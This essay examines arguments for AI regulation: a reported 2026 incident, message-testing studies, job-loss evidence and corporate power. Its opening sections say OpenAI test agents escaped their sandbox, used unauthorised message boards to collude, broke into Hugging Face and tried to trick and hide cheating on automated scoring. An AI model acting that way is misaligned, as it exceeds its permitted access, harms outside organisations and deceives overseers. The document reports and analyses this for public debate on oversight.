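On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that an autonomous AI agent system, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, had carried out the whole intrusion. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and some login credentials, but the company had found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not know whose AI was responsible, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

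Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the AI was its own. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of the test environment, which was meant to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to the test. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, and another was a more capable research prototype. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and later said that it had deactivated the prototype. It also reported a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's accounts on outside services, though nothing else as serious.

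According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the authorities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's fuller, 23-page analysis to a strange science fiction novel. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions in its analysis, and the attack ran from July 9 to July 13.

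The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in a blog post with the same title. About 1,200 agents, each meant to be working alone, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The prototype was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

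The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents did it. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for answers to the test. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that some did look for answers, but the most common purpose was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, told its readers that it had been getting the motive wrong since the attack.

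Greenblatt acknowledges the investigation's limits. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI restricted them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion spread or how well OpenAI investigated it. Almost all their data covered July 7 to 13, but OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

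### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk on American audiences while these accounts were coming out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on July 28 and 29, and the second on August 13 and 20.

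Engagious thought a speaker should begin with problems people already worry about, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risk, and then turn to regulation. In the first round, the evidence for catastrophic risk was warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024.

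For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", in which risks that had sounded like conjecture in July seemed real in August. The finished script had four steps:

1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
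2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
3. Future problems, namely people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Government action, on the grounds that the leading companies do not take safety seriously.

The last step of the script listed specific proposals. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and be able to shut their systems down in a crisis. Other proposals were tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

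According to Engagious, conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. They were more receptive to the specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them competently. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that if America restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same. Opponents of regulation often use this objection to end the discussion, but it led most of these men to support a binding international agreement. Engagious also tested an opposing script about AI's benefits for health, food and the economy, and reports that participants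 did not believe many of its claims.

Conservatives seem to have moved between the rounds, but the design can't show that the incident caused it. Engagious changed several things at once.

| | Round 1 (July) | Round 2 (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophic risk | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Science fiction | Not openly mentioned | Script acknowledged that the risk sounds like a Hollywood film |
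| Claim about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanising |
| Conservatives' view of catastrophic risk | Unconvinced | Found it plausible |

Any of these changes could have helped. Admitting that a claim sounds like something from a film may disarm a listener who was about to say so, and participants in August did bring up films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The claim that AI makes people dumber had failed to persuade because users didn't think it applied to them, and cutting an unconvincing argument can make the rest of a speech more believable.

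Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, and its summary omits group sizes and dial readings. A few talkative or unusual participants could account for much of the difference. Nobody outside the firm has published an analysis of the recordings, and nobody checked whether participants still believed in the risk a week later. The result is slightly more credible because Engagious had not predicted it. The spread of the news is also unlikely to explain the difference, because OpenAI's announcement was already a week old in the first round and most people in the second still hadn't heard of it.

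Even if the effect is real, the comparison is between an event and three executives, not experts in general. The executives are unusually unpersuasive to this audience because few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning several thousand people, including many who distrust experts, to hear the same script with executives, independent scientists, the incident or none of these.

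### Events also need witnesses

A demonstration does not remove the need for trust. The people in the Engagious groups could not inspect Hugging Face's servers and heard about the incident from a script, whose writers had relied on the companies and the press. The public record also depends on specialists at every stage, from the security staff who found the intrusion to the investigators who read the agents' transcripts.

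Listeners need less trust to accept an account of a break-in than a forecast of human extinction. The forecast depends on someone's judgement about something that has never happened, while the account requires only that several parties did not lie about a recent fact. Here the parties had different reasons to speak. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI then took responsibility for an embarrassing failure. Questions about insiders' motives are easier to answer when the victim and the culprit tell the same basic story.

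Some people were unmoved by the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies its author received after posting about it on Bluesky. One person called it "basically a marketing pitch". Another objected that AI agents have no intentions, so any intent came from the people who prompted them. A third attributed the behaviour to hacker stories and science fiction in the training data. Platformer's author, who disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, thought the marketing theory ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and law enforcement had become involved. The author answered the other two objections by arguing that a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care whether the thief is sentient.

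Only the marketing theory depends on the accounts being dishonest, and it doesn't easily explain why Hugging Face filed a police report. The other two objections accept that the break-in happened and dispute what it means. This helps people who want to discuss AI risk with sceptics, because the two sides can argue about what the break-in means without first agreeing on whom to believe.

The incident also reached people who don't usually repeat warnings about AI. *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI*, an opinion piece in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, predicted that "AI doomers" would use the incident to demand more oversight and conceded that "they have a point".

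### What one incident proves

The incident showed that AI agents could escape a test environment, cooperate in large numbers and attack a company that nobody had told them to attack. The Engagious script goes straight from there to the claim that AI will kill large numbers of people or take permanent control, which the incident did not show.

A sceptic can point out several differences between this incident and a catastrophe. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, with safeguards off, so the hacking was less surprising than the choice of target. The agents had the narrow aim of doing well on a test. Greenblatt reports that they tried many times to fool the scoring system and disguise their cheating, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The people who worry most about catastrophe would reply that they expect it to begin this way, with systems that pursue a narrow goal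 by means their makers didn't foresee, and that more capable systems would do more damage. The incident fits their account, but it also fits the view that such failures are costly, embarrassing and fixable.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far a belief should move. Suppose a listener thinks that an incident like this was 60% likely by mid-2026 if the catastrophic risk is serious, and 30% likely if it is not. A 10% belief in serious risk then rises to about 18%. If the listener thinks that careless companies made such an incident very likely either way, say 90% if the risk is serious and 80% if it is not, the belief rises only to about 11%. Both are increases, but neither justifies going from "implausible" to "proven".

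A vivid case can also mislead people about how often something happens, because they tend to judge frequency by how easily an example comes to mind, and a swarm of rogue agents comes to mind very easily. The 700 agents that joined the attack were not 700 separate failures, because they shared messages and mostly ran on the same model. PBS reports that Anthropic disclosed three other cases, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the public can't work out a rate from these cases without knowing both how many times companies ran similar agents without incident and how many incidents they kept to themselves. Campaigners can safely say that this keeps happening, but any rate they give would be a guess.

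Relying on events also has a practical drawback, because the first version of a story is often wrong. The second round of dial tests ended on August 20, and the outside investigation appeared on August 26 with a different account of the agents' motive. Anyone who had told audiences that the agents were simply stealing answers then had to correct the story or leave it wrong. Engagious' script also described the model as "engaging in deception". Most of the trickery the investigators found targeted the scoring system, so a well-informed opponent could call that phrase misleading if a speaker doesn't explain it.

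### What a sceptic can check

An account is easier to check when it separates what is known from what someone has inferred. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. "Confirmed" means that named evidence supports the claim, "assessed" means that a named source has interpreted the evidence and identified that evidence, and "corrected" means that a later statement changed an earlier one.

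| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face | Confirmed | Both companies published accounts |
| The agents mainly wanted the test answers | Corrected | The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found a different main purpose |
| Nobody tampered with Hugging Face's public models | Assessed | Hugging Face searched and found no evidence of it |
| OpenAI noticed the activity by itself | Unknown | The accounts conflict |
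| The usual safeguards would have stopped it | Unknown | They were off, and the outside investigators did not study them |

Suspicious listeners will look for details like the conflict over who noticed the attack first. OpenAI wrote that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had no idea until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. The break-in happened in either version, so a speaker can mention both without giving up anything important. Repeating only OpenAI's version may lose the audience when someone else brings up the other one. Mentioning that safeguards were off also weakens the story only a little, whereas having an opponent reveal it weakens the story a lot.

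Most listeners will never read a 23-page technical report, but they can benefit because hostile readers have. If a claim has been public for months, with dates and names attached, critics have had a chance to find any error. Even people who trust none of the authors then have some reason for confidence, provided that the critics could see enough to catch a mistake.

The investigators could see only part of the record of this incident. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, but it also set the terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This reassures only people who already trust the investigators. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders in future investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people and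 whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The outsiders would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. They would need deep access, and METR acknowledges that the work could take weeks or months.

American air-crash investigators can examine the wreckage without the airline's permission. AI has no equivalent investigators, and until it does, the company whose product failed will usually decide how much a sceptic can check. The rule in the Engagious script requiring companies to report worrying incidents could help with part of this. If it covered near misses as well as disasters, and the government published the reports, people could see how common such failures are without relying on whichever cases reach the news.

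## Arguing from job loss

The job-loss argument is that AI should be controlled because it threatens work, wages and dignity. Many people can see for themselves what AI does to their work, whereas they hear about runaway AI agents from companies and investigators. When researchers ask Americans to compare messages about AI, the job-loss argument does better than warnings of extinction. It does much less to make people act, and US labour figures for late 2026 show far smaller job losses than many people expect.

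### The argument and what a listener can check

Most adults depend on wages, and an employer who can get the same work done for less has a reason to lay people off and keep the savings. A common reply is that earlier technologies created new jobs to replace the old ones. That may happen again, but the new jobs may go to different people in different towns, and losing a job is costly even for those who find another. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports Goldman Sachs research in which workers aged 35 and over were hurt most, and finding a new job took about five weeks longer.

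AI can also weaken workers whom it never replaces. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company pays a claims clerk $60,000 a year and would have to spend $70,000 to find and train a successor. The clerk can hold out for a raise of nearly $10,000. If software could do the job tolerably for $45,000, the clerk would have no leverage to get a raise and might have to accept a pay cut. This effect would not appear in any count of layoffs, because the clerk still has a job.

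People's worries about AI and jobs go beyond money. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes research by the Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for AI regulation. In June 2025, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), and 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. People in its focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable. Americans were worried even though unemployment was only 4.2%, so Trippenbach and colleagues think people care about the quality of work as well as the number of jobs.

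Participants also described technological change as something that happens to them. This is close to the populist demand that ordinary people, not an elite, make the decisions that shape their lives. The strongest form of the job-loss argument is therefore that people whose work is at stake should have a say in how employers use AI, through law if necessary.

Listeners can accept much of the argument from job loss without trusting an expert or judging an expert's motives, because they can draw on what they have seen at work. Someone in a call centre knows whether a chatbot now answers the easy calls, whether the company has stopped replacing people who leave, and whether managers asked anyone's opinion first.

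However, many listeners have not yet seen AI job losses themselves. Only 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Large employers are more likely to use it, so the share of workers whose workplace uses AI may be higher, but employees of small firms may know about AI layoffs only from the news.

Experience can also make people optimistic about AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that workers in Western Europe whose jobs are highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to improve their earnings and prospects. If a speaker invites people to judge from their own workplace, some will judge in AI's favour. A single workplace also reveals little about the whole economy, so a speaker who moves from "this happened here" to "this will happen everywhere" is again asking the audience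 for trust.

### The Seismic message test

The Seismic Foundation compared the job-loss argument with other warnings to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, it showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

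Each person answered 15 MaxDiff questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, so they saw each message about three times on average. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers to match the country's population, including how people voted in 2024.

Messages about jobs ranked first on average, with messages about children close behind. The three messages about children scored more alike than those on any other theme, so wording mattered least there. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, who probably numbered little more than 100.

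Messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Weapons weren't necessarily those groups' favourite theme, since people aged 65 and over with adult children were also the group that responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. But the result complicates the claim that frightening, large-scale dangers don't move the public. A weapon that kills huge numbers of people is a catastrophic risk, and many conservatives were among the participants who took it most seriously. These participants may find an enemy with a weapon easier to picture than a machine with its own aims.

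Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk fared poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

The test's MaxDiff scores are relative, so the message in last place may still persuade people. Three sentences also can't represent every way of talking about extinction. The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, so speakers had no comparable incident to point to. The dial tests of August 2026 suggest that an account of the break-in made catastrophic risk plausible to some conservatives, so the ranking might be different now.

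The most awkward finding for the job-loss argument came from the focus groups. People cared a great deal about jobs and picked them as the theme most likely to make them act, but they rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position.

### Whom the Seismic Foundation wants to reach

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to begin with the people easiest to mobilize. To find them, they sorted respondents to the five-country survey into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and society, and recommended two of the groups.

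| | "Tech-Positive Urbanites" | "World Guardians" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Background | Highly educated, mostly in mid-level white-collar jobs | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
| Main worry about AI | Their own jobs and finances | Society and future generations |
| Political habits | Protest much more than average | Vote and sign petitions |

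Neither group resembles the audience that distrusts experts. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves observe that less well-off people are more distrustful of institutions and more worried about AI, and suggest that they see AI as part of a system that already works against them. They share the grievance the job-loss argument appeals to, but the advice is to recruit people who are more comfortable and more politically active.

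That may be sensible for an organisation that needs signatures soon, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. The Seismic Foundation's ranking covers the American public, and its published results do not separate people by their trust in experts. Trump voters are the nearest, though rough, substitute for people who distrust experts.

### Agreeing, promising and signing

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a politician makes the job-loss argument. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. The samples matched each country's adults by age, gender and region, but leaned slightly young and left-wing.

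Participants were pessimistic before they read anything. Among those who later read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They also knew little about the technology. Only 24% correctly said language models work by prediction, so their pessimism can't have come from a detailed understanding of AI.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could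 continue, so they gave it far more attention than most speeches get.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
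|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but the reduction came from the optimistic and balanced statements. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced one mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition. The pessimistic statement, which makes the job-loss argument, changed people's opinions but had no significant effect on volunteering for any of the three petitions.

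The drop in willingness to sign was concentrated among people who had no clear view of AI and jobs beforehand. Perhaps a petition seems unnecessary when a politician promises to handle both sides of a problem, though the experiment didn't test this. Speakers who add reassurance to the job-loss argument to sound reasonable risk losing signers, since the balanced statement won support for intervention but made people less willing to sign.

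Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Part of the gap comes from the survey's design, because the polling company allowed the link to the petitions only at the end, when people were ready to leave. Signing also meant taking a public position under one's own name, but a real campaign asks for that too, usually from people who aren't being paid to pay attention.

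The researchers could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects only on promises to sign. Despite the pessimism about jobs, 52% of those who signed chose the balanced petition, which welcomed AI while calling for workers to be protected. Another 36% chose the pessimistic petition and 12% the optimistic one.

The change in opinion didn't appear to last either. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later and found no difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 750 people, and the margin of error for comparing two groups was about 5 points. An effect of 2 or 3 points could therefore have gone undetected, but most of the original 6.7-point effect had probably disappeared.

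The effects were similar in all three countries and did not differ significantly by political ideology. This is mildly encouraging for anyone addressing a divided audience, but the study doesn't report results for people who distrust experts. The statements didn't make people think their own jobs were in more danger, and Battiston and colleagues infer that participants worried more about jobs across society than about their own. If so, the listener's workplace may serve mainly as evidence that the problem is real, while concern for other people motivates them to act.

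### What people want done about it

Participants in the same experiment could also choose which kinds of intervention they supported from nine policies, including a robot tax, a minimum wage, unemployment benefits, retraining and the breakup of large technology companies. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after people read any of the statements, including the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement had no clear advantage, except that its readers were more likely than readers of the optimistic statement to support taxing robots.

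Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked how a company's use of AI would affect profits, prices, product quality, skills, wages and hiring, then used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers. The largest group, 37.5%, thought AI would replace workers and harm consumers while benefiting only companies. Another 33.5% thought AI would mostly make workers better at their jobs, 17% didn't know, and 12% expected little change.

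Compared with people who thought AI would help workers, those who thought it would replace them were more likely to be white, rural, middle-aged and female. In the United States, they were also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In Canada, they were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. So the job-loss argument had a ready audience on the American right and the Canadian left. The American pattern may have changed, because in the mid-2026 Annenberg survey Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm jobs.

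This group was more likely to favour taxing and regulating AI, but also to favour reducing immigration, especially by low-skilled workers. Borwein and colleagues point out that populist parties responded to earlier waves of automation by blaming trade, offshoring and migrants. A speaker can therefore convince an audience that jobs are disappearing, and another politician can then direct the anger elsewhere. Linking the complaint to a specific rule about how employers use AI would presumably make this harder, though neither study tested that.

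### Job fears and trust in democracy

The job-loss argument may also weaken people's faith in the political system that would have to act on it. Using a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, 2026) found that people who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. The link remained after the researchers accounted for attitudes to technology, political views and social background.

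A survey can't show whether expecting AI to replace jobs lowers trust in democracy, because people disillusioned with politics may also expect the worst from technology. Granulo and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States, both nationally representative samples. Participants read either that AI would replace jobs or that it would create them. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

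The European survey took place in April and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026). Europeans were also less gloomy then than some coverage implies. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, which ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls well above the midpoint, but it is only 0.16 above.

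The experiments are more recent evidence of cause and effect, but they compared bad news with good news. If trust differs between the two groups, the bad news may have lowered it, the good news may have raised it, or both. The experiments therefore can't show how making the job-loss argument compares with saying nothing, which is what a campaigner needs to know.

Battiston and colleagues did include a group that read nothing, and their results suggest the opposite. People who read the pessimistic statement were as willing to sign a petition as that group, while the optimistic statement made people less willing. One possible reason for the difference is that signing a petition is a small, definite act, while "engaging politically" is vague and may sound tiring. Another is that the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, so readers learned of a danger and a response together.

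Granulo favours telling people that AI's effect on work isn't predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. This is plausible advice for audiences that distrust elites, because they may already believe that the powerful have settled the matter. Telling them only that their jobs are going could confirm that belief and give them a reason not to take part in politics. Mentioning a specific vote, bill or contract clause as well gives them something to do, although whether this restores their willingness to take part is untested.

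### The American labour record in 2026

On December 4, 2026, the US government reported an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November. Anyone who argues that AI is destroying jobs will hear this number cited against them, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce, and the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker could buy less.

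None of this shows that AI was the cause. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, and one economist Rainey quotes thought employers couldn't find enough people to hire. AI investment was also creating jobs in construction and equipment manufacturing.

Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that this total includes only announced layoffs. It omits hiring freezes, jobs that employers never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. Using a different method, Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The bank also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres had risen 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they rarely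 go to the people who lost office jobs.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of all announced cuts that month and a record. In October it recorded 1,265 such cuts, the lowest monthly total of the year. A speaker who had presented the May figure as the start of a wave of layoffs would have looked wrong by autumn.

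The losses are clearer in particular fields. Goldman Sachs sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the bank's August assessment that the effects were visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", and a later memo describing them as spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports a Stanford study from August in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% below its expected level.

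### When employers blame AI

Some of the 208,000 layoffs may have had little to do with AI. "AI washing" is the practice of blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons, such as to save money or move work abroad. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) describes a dispute at the Australian airline Qantas, which announced 850 job cuts and the outsourcing of some office work overseas as part of an AI-driven overhaul. The workers' union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs".

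There are grounds for suspicion in the United States too. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data didn't support employers' explanations. According to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), some companies were cutting jobs even though most executives saw no gain in productivity. If AI isn't making the remaining staff more productive, it is hard to see how it could be doing the work of those who left.

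However, a company can cut jobs because of AI even if AI doesn't do the work. Andy Challenger, of the firm that tracks layoffs, has argued that money for the jobs is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the people. An employer that spends heavily on chips and software may pay for them by cutting staff. From the worker's point of view, the job was still lost to AI, even though no machine learned to do it.

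Distrustful listeners may like the idea that companies falsely blame AI for job cuts, and it fits the complaint that employers make these decisions without asking anyone. But it undermines the rest of the argument. If AI is only an excuse, restricting it won't save the jobs, because companies will find another excuse. Listeners may also conclude that the technology is mostly hype, which would make warnings about its power harder to believe.

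Employees can often tell whether a former colleague's tasks went to software, to an office in Manila or to the people who stayed, and national statistics don't record this well. It is therefore better for a speaker to ask an audience what happened to the work than to assert that AI took it.

### The cost of a failed prediction

Listeners can check a forecast of job losses within a few years, unlike a forecast of extinction. They can therefore use it to judge the speaker's track record, the kind of evidence that Alvin Goldman thought might be the best guide for a novice. If the speaker exaggerates, the people who were unsure whether to trust them will find out.

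Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much trust a speaker loses when a forecast fails. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Reliable speakers' bold forecasts come true 80% of the time and unreliable speakers' 30% of the time. If the speaker predicts mass unemployment by a certain date and it doesn't happen, the listener's confidence that the speaker is reliable falls from 50% to about 22% (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.35)).

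Now the same speaker warns that AI could escape human control. Assume a reliable speaker would give this warning with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it isn't, while an unreliable one would give it with probability 0.8 either way. Before the failed forecast, the warning would have raised a listener's belief that the risk is serious from 10% to about 15%, but now it raises it only to about 12%. These probabilities are invented, but the warning loses force even if job loss and loss of control are unrelated, because the same person made both claims.

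A correct bold forecast would have raised the listener's confidence to 73%, but the speaker has to be right about the date as well as the trend. Goldman Sachs thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers, but it expects the layoffs to wait for a recession, because companies have historically saved such cuts for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Someone who names a year is therefore also predicting a recession, which economists find difficult. The forecast will also look like a false alarm if governments act in time to protect workers.

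Forecasts of mass job loss also depend on the authorities that the argument was supposed to avoid. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviewed 28 widely cited studies, 13 of which concluded that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement. It criticizes some of the most cited studies for relying solely on data from AI companies. A listener who suspects those companies of exaggerating their products' power has the same reason to doubt such studies as to doubt an executive's warning.

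Most Americans already expect AI to reduce job opportunities. TechEquity cites Quinnipiac polls in which that share rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. A dramatic forecast would therefore win over few more people and carry a good deal of risk. The table compares some claims a speaker might make with the evidence at the end of 2026.

| Claim | Evidence in the United States | Risk to the speaker |
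|---|---|---|
| Employers are blaming AI for layoffs | 208,000 layoffs by Goldman Sachs's count | Low, since it holds even if the employers are lying |
| AI is making it harder for young people to start in some fields | The Stanford study, and rising unemployment among young technology workers | Low to moderate, since other causes may contribute |
| AI is destroying jobs throughout the economy | Unemployment of 4.0%, with effects concentrated in a few industries | High |
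| Mass unemployment will arrive by a given year | Forecasts only, which depend partly on the next recession | Very high |

The points about bargaining power, dignity and having no say are safer because they describe present conditions and don't depend on unemployment rising. A clerk who can no longer ask for a raise because the company might buy software instead has a complaint even when unemployment is 4%. But such complaints are hard to measure, and an opponent can make them sound like mere feelings by asking for numbers, so a speaker needs examples from workplaces the audience knows.

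## Arguing from corporate power

The corporate-power argument is that the public should control AI because a few companies and their owners are now deciding everyone's future. Like the job-loss argument, it objects to powerful people making these decisions without asking anyone, but it doesn't depend on unemployment rising. In a British survey, most supporters of both the Green Party and the right-wing populist party Reform UK preferred a version of this argument to a pro-business alternative. In the United States, similar complaints have led to bans on building data centres. But the argument by itself gives listeners no reason to think that AI could escape its owners' control, and the anger it draws on can spread to the regulators and researchers on whom safety rules depend.

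### The argument and the step to loss of control

A few companies decide how capable AI becomes and when to release it. Their decisions affect people who have no say in them, and the owners keep most of the gains. If people who are harmed by a decision should have a say in it, the law should limit what the companies may do.

The claim that companies make these decisions alone is the easiest part of the argument to defend. McGuire, who wants America to keep its lead in AI, wrote *The Coming AI Backlash* for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He points out that the leading American companies have held back their most advanced models for fear of misuse, but that nothing obliges them to. The public therefore depends on the companies' choices even when they are cautious.

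The claim about who gains is easier to dispute, because people who use AI also benefit from it and nobody knows how the gains will eventually be divided. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, says in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of their experience with technology over the last 20 years. A defender of the companies might also reply that customers choose to buy AI and that voters can elect a government to regulate it, but job applicants can't opt out of the software an employer uses to sort their applications.

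This argument suits populist thinking, with citizens as the decent people and technology billionaires as the corrupt elite. It would give ordinary people the power to decide what others may build, which science-related populists already want, and it doesn't require the speaker to know better than the audience what is true. Schneier on Security's essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026) argues that Americans had mostly debated AI as humans against machines, a framing with little political force, and that populism against institutions describes the conflict better. In December 2025, President Trump had told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. The essay argues that this serves economic elites at the expense of populist consumer protections, and suggests that the issue could divide Trump's movement. So far, Republicans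 have become friendlier to AI in general but more hostile to data centres near their homes.

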